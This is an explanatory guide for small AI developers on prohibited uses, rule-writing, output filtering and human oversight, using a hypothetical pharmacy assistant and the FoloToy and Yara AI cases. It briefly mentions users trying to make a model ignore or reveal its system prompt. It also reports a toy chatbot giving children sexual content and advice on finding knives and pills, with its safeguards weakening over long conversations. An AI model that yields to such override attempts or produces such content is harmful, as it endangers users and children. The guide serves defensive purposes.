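# Practical safety practices for small AI developers: prohibited uses, output filtering and human oversight

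## What is a small AI developer, and what can it control?

A small AI developer is a company of a few to a few hundred people that builds a product with artificial intelligence, usually on a model that another company made. European Union law defines company size more precisely, by headcount and finances. Typical products are customer-service assistants, tools that summarise medical notes, and programs that sort insurance claims. Most now use a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The general model that a product is built on is called its base model.

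A small AI developer seldom employs anyone who works only on safety, but it can adopt four practices early on. It can write down what the system may not do and enforce those rules, filter the system's outputs before they reach anyone, send sensitive decisions to a person, and record every change so that it can trace a fault and undo its cause. How much each practice achieves depends on which parts of the product the company controls, and that depends first of all on where the model comes from.

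### Renting, fine-tuning or training a model

Most small developers probably rent access to a model that runs on the supplier's computers. Their software sends text to the model and gets text back through an interface (an API). *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents, which are systems in which a model works through several steps and uses other software to finish a task. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, whose makers do not release them for download, and 14 did no further training on the models they used. The sample runs from startups to global enterprises and began with the researchers' own contacts at large technology companies, so it is not representative of small firms. But the teams avoided further training because it takes a lot of effort and they would have to repeat it when the model's version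 changed, and both problems should be harder for a small developer.

A renter controls everything around the model but has almost no control over the model itself. It cannot see or edit the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces. Some suppliers let customers train a closed model further, as *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) notes, but the supplier still holds the resulting model. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, advises suppliers of the most advanced rented models to publish terms of use, filter content, limit the rate of requests, monitor for misuse, and set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a model. These measures give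 the renter's users some protection, but they can also change the renter's product at times the renter did not choose. Pan and colleagues describe teams that kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their product.

An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download. A company can run its copy on its own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from its own trade. Only three of the 20 interviewed teams used open models, either because their volume made renting too expensive or because regulation kept them from sharing sensitive data. Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, as Srikumar and colleagues note, and the maker of an open model has few direct ways to monitor what others do with it. If a company fine-tunes on thousands of cheerful support chats and this makes the model less likely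 to refuse questions about doses, the maker is unlikely to notice. The maker also cannot switch the copy off, though the licence may still restrict who uses it and where.

Small developers rarely train a model from scratch because it costs so much, as the American company Arcee AI illustrates. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters (another word for weights), trained on 17 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* gives the company's own figure of $20 million for four models over six months, including salaries, data and computing. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* gives the same sum for the 33-day training of the largest model alone, and reports that Arcee had a team of 30 and just under $50 million in total capital. On either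 account, Arcee spent about two fifths of its capital on this work. It also relied on the data firm Datology, which its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, described as almost an extension of Arcee's research team.

| | Rents a base model | Fine-tunes an open-weight model | Trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, documents, tools, filters and logs around the model | Full control | Full control | Full control |
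| The model's weights | No control, or limited fine-tuning through the supplier | Can adjust them by further training | Full control |
| The original training data | No control | No control | Chooses it |
| When a model version goes out of service | The supplier decides | The company decides for its own copy | The company decides |
| Outside monitoring for misuse | The supplier may monitor | None, unless a hosting service runs the model | None, unless a hosting service runs the model |

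The top row of the table matters most for early safety work because it is the same for everyone. All four practices act mainly on the parts around the model.

### One message, part by part

A hypothetical company of eight people rents a base model and sells an assistant built on it to online pharmacies. The assistant handles 10,000 messages a day. It answers questions about orders, proposes refunds, and passes questions about medicines to pharmacists. At 30 seconds for each message and its reply, one person would need about 83 hours to read a day's traffic. Even if all eight employees did nothing else for an eight-hour day, they would have only 64 hours for reading. Most replies therefore go out without anyone checking them, and the company has to build its safety measures into the product.

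A customer might write that a box of tablets arrived torn, request a refund, and also ask whether they can take two tonight because they missed yesterday's.

The company has the least control over the user input, which is the message itself. People can type anything, including attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. The company's usage policy applies here, and it lists what the pharmacies and their customers may not do with the product.

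Before the message reaches the model, the company's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of it. The system prompt contains much of the behaviour specification, the rules for what the system itself must and must not do, such as never stating a dose, passing medicine questions to a pharmacist and following this pharmacy's refund terms. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of deployed agents had prompts of under 500 tokens, a page of text at most. Their accompanying interviews found very long prompts mainly in products for outside clients that needed many guardrails. A written instruction makes a behaviour likely but not certain.

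The software also adds retrieved documents, here the customer's order record and the pharmacy's returns policy. The base model has no other source for either. If the software retrieves last year's policy, even an excellent model will give a fluent but wrong answer.

The base model receives all of this as one long text and produces a reply, a request to use a tool, or both. The model is the only part the eight employees cannot alter, although they choose which model to rent and, as long as the supplier offers it, which version.

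Tools are functions in the developer's software, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a documentation page for developers who rent its models, describes the sequence in five steps. The developer's software sends the model a request with a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use with it. The developer's software runs the call and sends the result back to the model, which then writes its final reply or calls another tool.

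So the model never moves any money. It writes text proposing a refund, and the developer can add any step between that proposal and the payment, including a wait for someone's approval. Requiring a person's approval before anything happens is called having a human in the loop, and for refunds the natural place for that approval is before the payment. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in values that their code already has. If a refund function takes the order number from the customer's session instead of from the model, a customer who gets the model to propose refunding a stranger's order still can't get that refund.

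The output filter comes next. It checks the model's output before it goes any further, using anything from a simple word list to a second model. If the model has told the customer to take two tablets, contrary to its instructions, the filter is the last automatic check that can stop the reply.

The log records inputs, the documents the software retrieved, the tools the model called and outputs. The company cannot explain a bad answer a month later from the log alone, because by then it may have rewritten the prompt and changed the model. It also needs a release record, which is a dated list of the exact version of every part that was live at a given time. Recording is therefore the only one of the four practices that covers every part of the product.

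### Who answers for what

At least three organisations are involved in producing that one reply. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), an Australian government publication, names their roles. A model developer prepares training data and trains, fine-tunes, tests and validates models. A system developer designs, builds, tests or adapts the whole system, including by connecting a model to databases, filters, user interfaces and tools. A deployer uses an AI system to provide a product or service. In the example, the supplier of the base model is the model developer, the company of eight is the system developer, and each online pharmacy is a deployer.

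One organisation may hold several of these roles. Fine-tuning counts as model development under the Australian definitions, so a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and builds a product on it is both model developer and system developer. A pharmacy that built its own assistant would be both system developer and deployer. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre notes that the amount of customisation may affect whether an activity is deployment or development, so a pharmacy that rewrites an assistant's system prompt might also count as a developer. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever builds an AI system and puts it on the market.

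The division matters because each party knows something the others do not. BSA, a trade association of software companies, argues that the developer of a base model generally has no insight into how another firm customises it or how a deployer uses it. BSA has an interest in narrow duties for its members, but its observation fits the pharmacy case well enough. The model supplier has never seen the returns policy, and the eight employees may not know that one pharmacy has stopped staffing its night desk. That change would matter because, in the Australian centre's example, a chatbot is low-risk when it answers simple questions while staff can monitor it, but the risk grows once it runs around the clock, unsupervised, on harder questions.

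For products built on open models, Partnership on AI lists 15 safety measures and assigns each to one or more primary actors. Filtering the training data, building safeguards into the model and releasing it in stages fall to the model's maker. "Application developers", a term that covers the company of eight, are among the primary actors for six measures:

- disclosing that content is AI-generated
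- safety measures specific to the use, such as the product's own filters and output restrictions
- monitoring for misuse and unintended uses
- channels for reporting incidents
- consequences for users who break the rules
- transparency reports

The checklist concerns open models, but it also gives developers who build applications on closed models a duty to add filters and output restrictions, even if their supplier is careful. Partnership on AI acknowledges that these measures take a lot of resources, especially for smaller organisations, but does not explain how a company of eight people could obtain those resources.

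Srikumar and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of AI supply chains, also warn that when duties are spread over several companies, none of them may take responsibility. The Australian remedy is for the parties to write down who monitors the system's performance, who can intervene, and who deals with faults and disputed outcomes. For the company of eight, this might be one page in its contract with each pharmacy.

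In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if someone else designed or provides the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A British pharmacy could not excuse a breach by blaming its supplier, so it has good reason to question the supplier closely before signing a contract.

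### Four failures of the pharmacy assistant

The assistant might tell the customer with the torn box to take two tablets. That would be harmless with some medicines but could be dangerous with others, and the assistant has no information about what else the customer takes. The company has more defences against a wrong dosage than against any other failure: an instruction never to state a dose, a filter that looks for doses in replies, and a pharmacist who should have received the question instead.

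An assistant might leak a customer's address to a former partner who has the order number and asks where the parcel is going. A filter can easily recognise an address, but a correct reply to the right customer may also contain one. The developer can better prevent the leak by restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's records, so that the model never receives anyone else's.

It is easy to miss when an assistant working from an old policy politely refuses a refund that the customer is entitled to. British customers have separate statutory rights for faulty goods and for changing their minds, and a shop's own terms may add a longer returns period. The Competition and Markets Authority wants someone with appropriate experience to review regularly whether an agent's refund decisions reflect these differences. A filter for harmful content would not flag a polite refusal. The refusal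 also involves no tool call, so a person who approves every proposed refund will never see the ones the assistant failed to propose. The developer can find these refusals by reading the log, or learn about them from complaints.

Last, a customer ends a complaint about a late delivery by saying that it hardly matters, because they do not plan to be here next week. The assistant apologises for the delay and gives a tracking number. The reply is accurate, and a filter that checks only replies would let it through. To catch this failure, the company also has to check incoming messages for signs of self-harm, and it needs a plan for how to respond, including when the pharmacy is closed.

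## Which uses and behaviours should be prohibited, and how are the rules enforced?

Three sets of prohibitions apply to a product like the pharmacy assistant. Legal prohibitions apply to everyone, those in the usage policy apply to the product's users, and those in the behaviour specification apply to the product itself. Developers can easily mix them in one document, which makes it unclear who each rule applies to.

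A customer who asks the pharmacy's AI assistant whether they can take two tablets tonight is asking a sensible question and breaks no rule. Only the assistant can do wrong, by answering, so the prohibition belongs in the behaviour specification. A customer who sends in a forged prescription is breaking the law, and the usage policy should forbid it too, so that the pharmacy can close the account without waiting for a prosecution. If a pharmacy asked the company of eight for a feature that scores how stressed its staff sound on the phone, the European Union's AI Act would almost certainly forbid the feature, whatever the two companies agreed.

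The remedies also differ. A company that breaks the law may face a regulator or a court, and a customer who breaks the usage policy can lose access. When the assistant breaks the behaviour specification, the developer has to fix the fault in the product. OpenAI sets rules for its customers in its usage policies and rules for its models in a separate behaviour specification, the Model Spec. Under the Model Spec, a developer's instructions can change many of a model's defaults but cannot lift certain limits that OpenAI sets.

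### Where the first draft comes from

A company that rents its base model has already accepted one set of rules. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate its usage policies, and a company agrees to the terms by signing up. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies more widely, because its definition of a user includes the end users of any product that integrates Anthropic's models. If the assistant ran on one of those models, the policy would cover the customer with the torn box, who has probably never heard of it. The company therefore has to include the relevant rules in its own documents.

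Most of the bans in these policies cover things a pharmacy assistant should have nothing to do with, such as weapons, malware and election interference, but a few matter a great deal. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbids customers to build tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also forbids implying that the AI holds professional credentials, or automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include medicine and finance.

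Anthropic's definition of similar advice is easier for a developer to apply because it mostly describes acts that an engineer can recognise in a chat log. OpenAI's wording requires the developer to find out which advice needs a licence in each country where it sells. Anthropic's medical category includes diagnosing a condition, interpreting someone's symptoms, and recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a medication, "including dose". A qualified person with the authority to change such advice must review it before it reaches the person who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI produced it. The requirement doesn't cover general information about how a treatment works or help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given.

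Small developers who plan to train a model later could break either policy without realising it. Anthropic forbids customers to train an AI model on its models' outputs without permission, and OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train alternatives to its own models. A company that wanted to save money by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a year of the assistant's replies would need to check these terms first.

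Suppliers also change their rules. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021, and the latest change took effect 30 days after it was announced. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes for high-stakes uses and for children as clarifications. Anthropic made a larger change. In an earlier update, it had limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing products and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies them to anyone who uses the models to make a high-risk recommendation. A developer that sold a dosing tool to pharmacists under the old exemption could now be in breach even if its code hasn't changed. Developers would benefit from writing the date of the supplier's policy at the top of their own and having one employee check for a newer version every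 month.

With an open-weight model, the licence takes the place of the supplier's policy. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy that forbids uses such as the unlicensed practice of medicine. The Apache 2.0 licence, which several other makers use, lists no forbidden uses, so a company building on a model under that licence may have to write every rule itself.

The next source for the draft is the law. Article 5 of the AI Act contains the practices that the European Union bans outright, and most of them have applied since February 2025:

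- manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty, with similar effects
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images
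- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people by their faces or other biometric data in public, in real time, for law enforcement, outside narrow exceptions

A 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. NetLaw, a law firm, says the ban applies from 2 December 2026. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, says it took effect earlier and that 2 December was the deadline for systems already on the market. That date has passed, so the ban now covers old and new systems on either reading.

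Little of Article 5 applies to an online pharmacy. The exploitation ban might apply if someone tuned the assistant to sell expensive supplements to frightened or confused customers. The company of eight can most simply comply with the imagery ban by not connecting an image generator. Local law can be stricter. Illinois banned the use of AI for therapy in August 2025, and Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported that other American states had also begun to regulate AI therapy apps. An assistant that responds to a distressed customer with a course of counselling could fall under such a law even though its makers only meant to sell an order-tracking tool.

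The company can use a published list to check for hazards that neither lawyers nor suppliers have pointed out. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests models against 12 categories of hazard: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice, including health advice. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends the benchmark for content that is socially harmful or illegal "in Western context".

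The eight employees would probably learn more from spending an hour discussing what each of the 12 categories could look like in a pharmacy chat than from copying the categories into a policy. Defamation seems less remote once they imagine the assistant telling a customer that a named courier stole the parcel. Self-harm and specialised advice need rules immediately. The list describes harmful content, so it has no category for a polite refusal of a refund that the customer is owed. IMDA treats that kind of error as a separate risk, inaccuracy, which includes false statements about a company's own policies.

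### Rewriting "no medical advice"

A first draft usually contains rules like "no medical advice". Two reasonable people may disagree about whether this rule lets the assistant quote the storage instructions from a leaflet or say "most people find that's fine". Until the company settles such questions, it cannot test the rule, and a pharmacist reviewing the log cannot say whether a reply broke it. After an afternoon's work with one of the client pharmacies, the rule might look like this.

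| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every message that the assistant sends to a customer, in any language and at any hour. Messages that a pharmacist writes are outside the rule. |
| Definition | Medical advice is any statement about whether this customer should start, stop, skip, combine or change a medicine, how much to take or when, or what a symptom means. |
| Allowed case | "Does this need to go in the fridge?" Quote the storage line from the leaflet that the pharmacy has approved. |
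| Forbidden case | "I missed yesterday's tablet. Can I take two tonight?" Give no answer and no hint of one, including "usually" or "most people". |
| Borderline case | "What dose does it say on my label?" Do not repeat the dose. Tell the customer where to find the label and offer the pharmacist. |
| Exception | If the customer describes an overdose, trouble breathing or another emergency on the pharmacy's list, tell them to call the emergency number at once. |
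| Response | Tell the customer that a pharmacist has to answer this, pass the conversation on, and give the waiting time. If no pharmacist is on duty, give the out-of-hours number. Then deal with the rest of the message. |

The definition borrows from Anthropic's, with "skip" and "combine" added because pharmacy customers ask about both. The rule for the borderline case is stricter than Anthropic's policy seems to require, since a pharmacist or doctor has already set the dose on the label. The company might still choose the stricter rule because the order record could be out of date, and because a flat ban on stating doses is much easier to check automatically. The drawback is that customers who have thrown away the box and only want to know the dose on the label can't get it from the assistant. If many such requests appear in the log, the company can revisit the decision.

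Drafters easily forget the exception for emergencies. Telling someone to call an ambulance means interpreting a symptom, so a strict reading of the definition would forbid the most useful thing the assistant could do. The rule also needs to specify a response. If it stops at "do not answer", the model has to improvise a refusal, which could deny the customer with the torn box a refund as well as a medical answer.

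Wording this precise can go almost unchanged into the system prompt. It can also serve as the policy for output filters that use a model to check text against written rules. The cases in the table can become the first test questions.

### Listing what the product is for

Even well-written bans require someone to think of each harm in advance. The pharmacy assistant has five purposes: order status, delivery problems, returns and refunds, opening hours, and passing medicine questions to a pharmacist. If the behaviour specification allows only those and sets one standard response for everything else, the company does not need separate rules about poetry, tax advice or lock-picking.

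The shorter list, of permitted uses, is easier to enforce because it is finite. The company can write 50 test messages for each permitted use and a mixed batch for everything else. For the mixed batch, it only has to check whether the assistant declined. IMDA's kit includes a similar test, in which testers ask about topics outside the application's domain and check that it responds suitably without making something up. The company can also use the list to decide which tools to connect. For example, if changing a delivery address is not a permitted use, the assistant should not have a function for it.

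An assistant limited to permitted uses still needs some explicit bans. For example, it could leak a customer's address to a former partner who asks about an order, which is a permitted topic. Customers also mix permitted and forbidden requests in one message, so a person or a system still has to judge what is allowed. An assistant with a narrow remit can also become useless by refusing anything oddly phrased, so IMDA recommends testing whether an application has become too conservative as well as whether it produces harmful content.

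This approach suits the pharmacy well because its customers want something specific. It is much less suited to products meant for open conversation, such as those made by the two companies described below.

### Enforcement before and after the filter

An output filter can catch a breach only after the model has produced it. Several other measures act earlier or later, and a small company can afford most of them.

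The company of eight can use its contract to oblige a pharmacy to do something, such as staff the queue of medicine questions. The contract can also require the pharmacy to include the usage rules in its own terms, which the company needs because the pharmacy's customers have no agreement with anyone else. Anthropic requires every consumer chatbot built on its models to disclose that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface, and the contract can specify who displays that notice. The contract gives the company a right to act on a breach, but the company has to find the breach some other way.

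Identity checks work well in a pharmacy, where most customers log in to see their orders. But a login only identifies an account, so a 15-year-old with a parent's phone will pass. Age checks on AI toys have this gap by design, since an adult buys and sets up the toy for a child to talk to, and checking the buyer provides almost no information about the user.

Limits on tools are the most dependable of these measures because they apply regardless of what text the model produces. For example, the refund function can reject any sum above the price of the order, or a second refund for the same parcel. Anthropic insists that limits on speed, force or dose in equipment that could hurt someone come from the machine or from a controller "independent of model output", and the same principle should apply to money. Tool limits cannot prevent harm caused by words alone, such as the assistant telling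 someone to take two tablets.

The developer therefore relies largely on the system prompt to control wording, and should test how well it does so. IMDA's kit lists the system prompt among the components to examine when an application's outputs fall short. A simple test is to run the same messages with and without the prompt. Suppose the company writes 200 messages that ask about doses in different ways, and the model states a dose in 150 replies without the system prompt but in only four with it.

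In this invented example the prompt makes a large difference, but four failures in 200 trials is still a rate of 2%. If 300 of the day's 10,000 messages ask about doses, around six customers a day would still be given one. Even if there were no failures in 200 trials, a statistical rule of thumb says the true rate could still be as high as three in 200, or 1.5%, which would mean four or five customers a day. The estimate also depends on the test messages, which the company's own staff will probably write more clearly than a worried customer would.

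If the model declines most dose questions even without the system prompt, the company is relying on its supplier's training, which can change with the next version of the model. The prompt reaches the model in the same stream of text as the customer's message, so a determined customer can try to get the model to ignore it. Customers may also get the model to reveal the prompt. IMDA counts system prompts among the sensitive data that an application can leak, so passwords and private details about pharmacies should never go in one.

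Abuse reports depend on somebody noticing a failure and minding enough to complain. Customers will use a "report this answer" button for rude replies and obvious nonsense, but rarely for wrong answers that pleased them, and a person who believes a false statement about the returns policy has no reason to press it. Reports are easy to collect, though, and at 10,000 messages a day they are one of the few ways to learn about failures that nobody thought to test for.

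Anthropic describes penalties that escalate from a warning, through slower or limited access, to suspension and termination. It also says that a block by one of its automatic safeguards does not by itself mean that the user has broken the policy. OpenAI lets customers appeal. A small company can easily adopt both graduated penalties and appeals, but it should be careful about what it suspends. A pharmacy, for example, can cut off a customer's access to the chat and leave the pharmacist's phone line open, since someone who tried to trick the assistant may still need their heart medicine. Suspended users can return under another name, and a business that loses one supplier can go to another.

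### The FoloToy teddy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of four toys containing AI chatbots. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) noted that companies marketed such toys for children aged 3 to 12, although most ran on the same technology as chatbots for adults. Some toymakers had clearly added safeguards, but these varied in quality and sometimes failed entirely.

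The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, a company in Singapore. Walker reported in *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*, for The New York Times, that the problems appeared almost as soon as testing began. According to AFP, when the researchers brought up the word "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's preferences. It became more graphic in conversations of up to an hour.

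Kumma's owners could choose which model powered the bear. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, attributes the sexual conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was the default, and the advice on finding knives, pills and matches to tests with a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI could therefore enforce its policy only in conversations that used its own model. Only FoloToy could set a rule for the bear that applied whichever model the owner chose.

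OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of the report. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (2025) that the developer had violated its policies, which prohibit using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then stopped selling all its products and, as Futurism reported, announced a company-wide safety audit.

FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a full week of review and testing, and said it had strengthened its content moderation. The website where owners choose a model now listed two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* confirmed the return and cited a statement on FoloToy's site that the bear used a chatbot from Coze,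 a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, reported in December that the Kumma bear no longer explained how to light matches or described kinks when PIRG tested it again. FoloToy had changed models and safeguards at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can say which change caused the improvement. Landymore suspected that most of it came from the new model.

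In December 2025 two US senators asked FoloToy and five other toymakers what safeguards they had, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. A second letter, which her office published in February 2026, asked FoloToy's chief executive for clarification and more information on the same questions.

The suspension kept the bear off the shelves only briefly, but it seems to have helped push a small company to fix its product within weeks, which is a better result than most policies achieve. It followed a consumer group's report, and nothing either company has published suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had found the problem first.

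A year later PIRG tested seven toys, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The safety filters on those two toys became less reliable as the conversations went on. The 200 separate dose questions in the example above would miss this kind of failure, so the company of eight should also run some conversations of 30 or 40 messages that end with the dose question.

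### Yara AI

Yara AI, which offered emotional support through an AI chatbot, had been far more careful than FoloToy but closed in the same month as the FoloToy affair. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) is based mainly on interviews with one founder, Joe Braidwood. The company had raised less than $1 million and had users in the low thousands. Its other founder, Richard Stott, was a clinical psychologist, an early employee had a background in AI safety, and mental health professionals sat on an advisory board.

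Yara used many of the measures one could reasonably ask of a small developer. It gave the system strict instructions, used AI agents to supervise the conversations, and filtered what users wrote. It avoided OpenAI's models because Braidwood thought them too prone to flattery. After the Illinois law passed, the team built two modes, one for emotional support and one that tried to move people towards professional help as quickly as possible.

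Deciding when to switch was difficult. Braidwood concluded that the difference between everyday wellness and clinical care is important but that nobody has defined it clearly, so the company had to write its own definition. If a person's faculties no longer seemed normal, the system should stop giving support and push them towards care. But people in trouble do not always know it, and someone who starts a conversation about bad sleep may be in crisis a week later. Braidwood said the kind of model behind today's chatbots is "just not very good at longitudinal observation", meaning it misses small signs that build up over time.

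A behaviour specification can forbid a particular statement much more easily than a gradual failure to notice warning signs. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about mental health chatbots in general, where the danger may lie in replies that are slightly too agreeable or miss a small warning, both of which safety filters struggle to block. The pharmacy assistant faces a milder version of this problem when a customer mentions, at the end of a complaint, that they do not plan to be here next week. It can at least hand that customer to someone else and return to parcel queries, whereas Yara had no other task to return to because conversation was its whole product.

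The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Braidwood himself says nothing alarming ever happened on Yara. The company ran out of money in July, four months before it closed, and the Illinois law had made it harder to raise more, although Braidwood also said that safety worries kept him from pitching to an interested investor. He has since started a company that works on transparency in AI safety, so he has some interest in concluding that existing safeguards fall short. Still, a team with unusual expertise examined its own rules closely and decided they would not work for the users who needed them most. A developer deciding which uses to prohibit can also choose not to offer the product at all.

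### Are published policies more than paper?

Critics of usage policies argue that suppliers publish long lists of bans but do little to find out who is breaking them. PIRG tested this by signing up as a developer. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop PIRG from building the bear there.

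Google forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that their sellers claimed used Google's Gemini models. In 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, yet FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Outsiders could not tell whether FoloToy was making a false claim or had opened a new account under another name.

According to its changelog, OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, then replaced registration with a mix of automated and manual monitoring. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG reports, thinks suppliers should at least keep a list of everyone who has declared that their product is for children.

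Auditing is also weak. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, organised a letter in which experts and organisations asked makers of AI toys to disclose how they design and test them, which suggests that this information isn't public. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". A rule that broad could also discourage outside tests like the one that exposed Kumma, although there are good reasons to stop strangers from attacking a live service. A small developer can do better by stating in its own policy that it welcomes good-faith testing and giving an address for the results.

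OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts when it finds a violation, and that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help keep its services from harming minors. The FoloToy suspension supports part of this, since the written policy gave OpenAI grounds to cut off a paying customer within days. Suppliers could add that a sign-up form stops only honest applicants. Cross answers that companies that have not released a child-safe version of their own chatbots should not let anyone with a credit card build one.

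The evidence so far supports the critics' view of the suppliers. Suppliers do enforce their rules, but enforcement often seems to begin with a newspaper story, so a pharmacy should not count on the base model's supplier to notice problems with the pharmacy's assistant.

The objection has less force against the company of eight because it is small. OpenAI cannot interview every developer who signs up, but a company with 40 client pharmacies can talk to each of them before signing a contract and read a sample of their conversations every week. It can also make its policy auditable with little effort by keeping a sheet with one line for each rule, listing who owns it, which test messages cover it, when someone last ran them, how many breaches turned up, and what the company did about each. If a rule has no tests and no recorded breaches after six months, probably nobody has been enforcing it.

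## How do output filters work?

An output filter turns a written rule, such as the pharmacy's ban on medical advice, into a check that software can run on every reply. The simplest filters compare characters and finish in under a millisecond. The most elaborate are language models that take the written rule as part of their input, and some of them need several seconds. A small developer will usually want more than one kind, because the simple filters miss many violations and the elaborate ones are slow.

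### Word lists, patterns and format checks

A word list flags any text that contains a listed word. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes software that routes requests to different models, includes keyword patterns among the checks that take less than a millisecond. A list works well for words that should never appear in a pharmacy chat, such as slurs or the name of a recalled medicine.

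Exact matching can flag harmless text. In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters inside the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Matching only whole words prevents that mistake, but misspelled words still get through.

A fuzzy word list also accepts near matches, which programs often measure by edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. Suppose the list contains "ibuprofen" and a customer types "ibuprophen". Turning the first into the second takes at least two edits, replacing the f with a p and inserting an h, so a filter that allows an edit distance of 2 catches the misspelling.

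Two edits are too many for a short word. "Does" is two edits from "dose", so a filter that allows two edits when looking for "dose" would flag a large share of ordinary English. The number of edits allowed should therefore grow with the length of the word. Fuzzy matching is more useful on customers' messages than on replies, since language models rarely misspell anything. Neither kind of list would catch medical advice that contains no medical words, such as "most people just have it along with tonight's".

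Personal data often has a recognisable format, so a filter can search for the format instead of particular words. A British postcode has one or two letters, a digit, sometimes another letter or digit, then a digit and two letters. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a program can discard about nine in ten random strings of digits of the right length. These patterns miss an address that someone describes in words, such as "the green door opposite the station".

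A pattern also can't show whose postcode it has matched. But the company's software has the logged-in customer's record, so it can allow that customer's postcode and the one in the pharmacy's returns address, and flag any other postcode. For sensitive information with no fixed format, *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a language model check the prompts people send to coding assistants against a plain-language policy file.

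A format check lists what may pass and rejects everything else. When the assistant proposes a refund, the software can require exactly three fields: an item from this order, an amount no higher than the item's price, and a reason from a list of six. If the model adds a fourth field, the proposal fails. The check won't detect a false reason, such as "damaged in transit" for a parcel that arrived intact.

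Format checks do little for free text, because any sentence passes them. The developer can reduce the amount of free text by having the model return only a status, such as "delayed". The software can then insert a sentence about delays that an employee wrote and checked in advance.

### Trained classifiers

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to train a classifier. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns what distinguishes the two groups. It never receives the policy itself as input, so if the pharmacy changed its rule on repeating the dose from a label, the developer would have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier.

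Some classifiers return a label, and others return a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the developer turns into a decision by setting a threshold. Qwen3Guard, an open model, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) points out that someone still has to decide how to handle controversial text.

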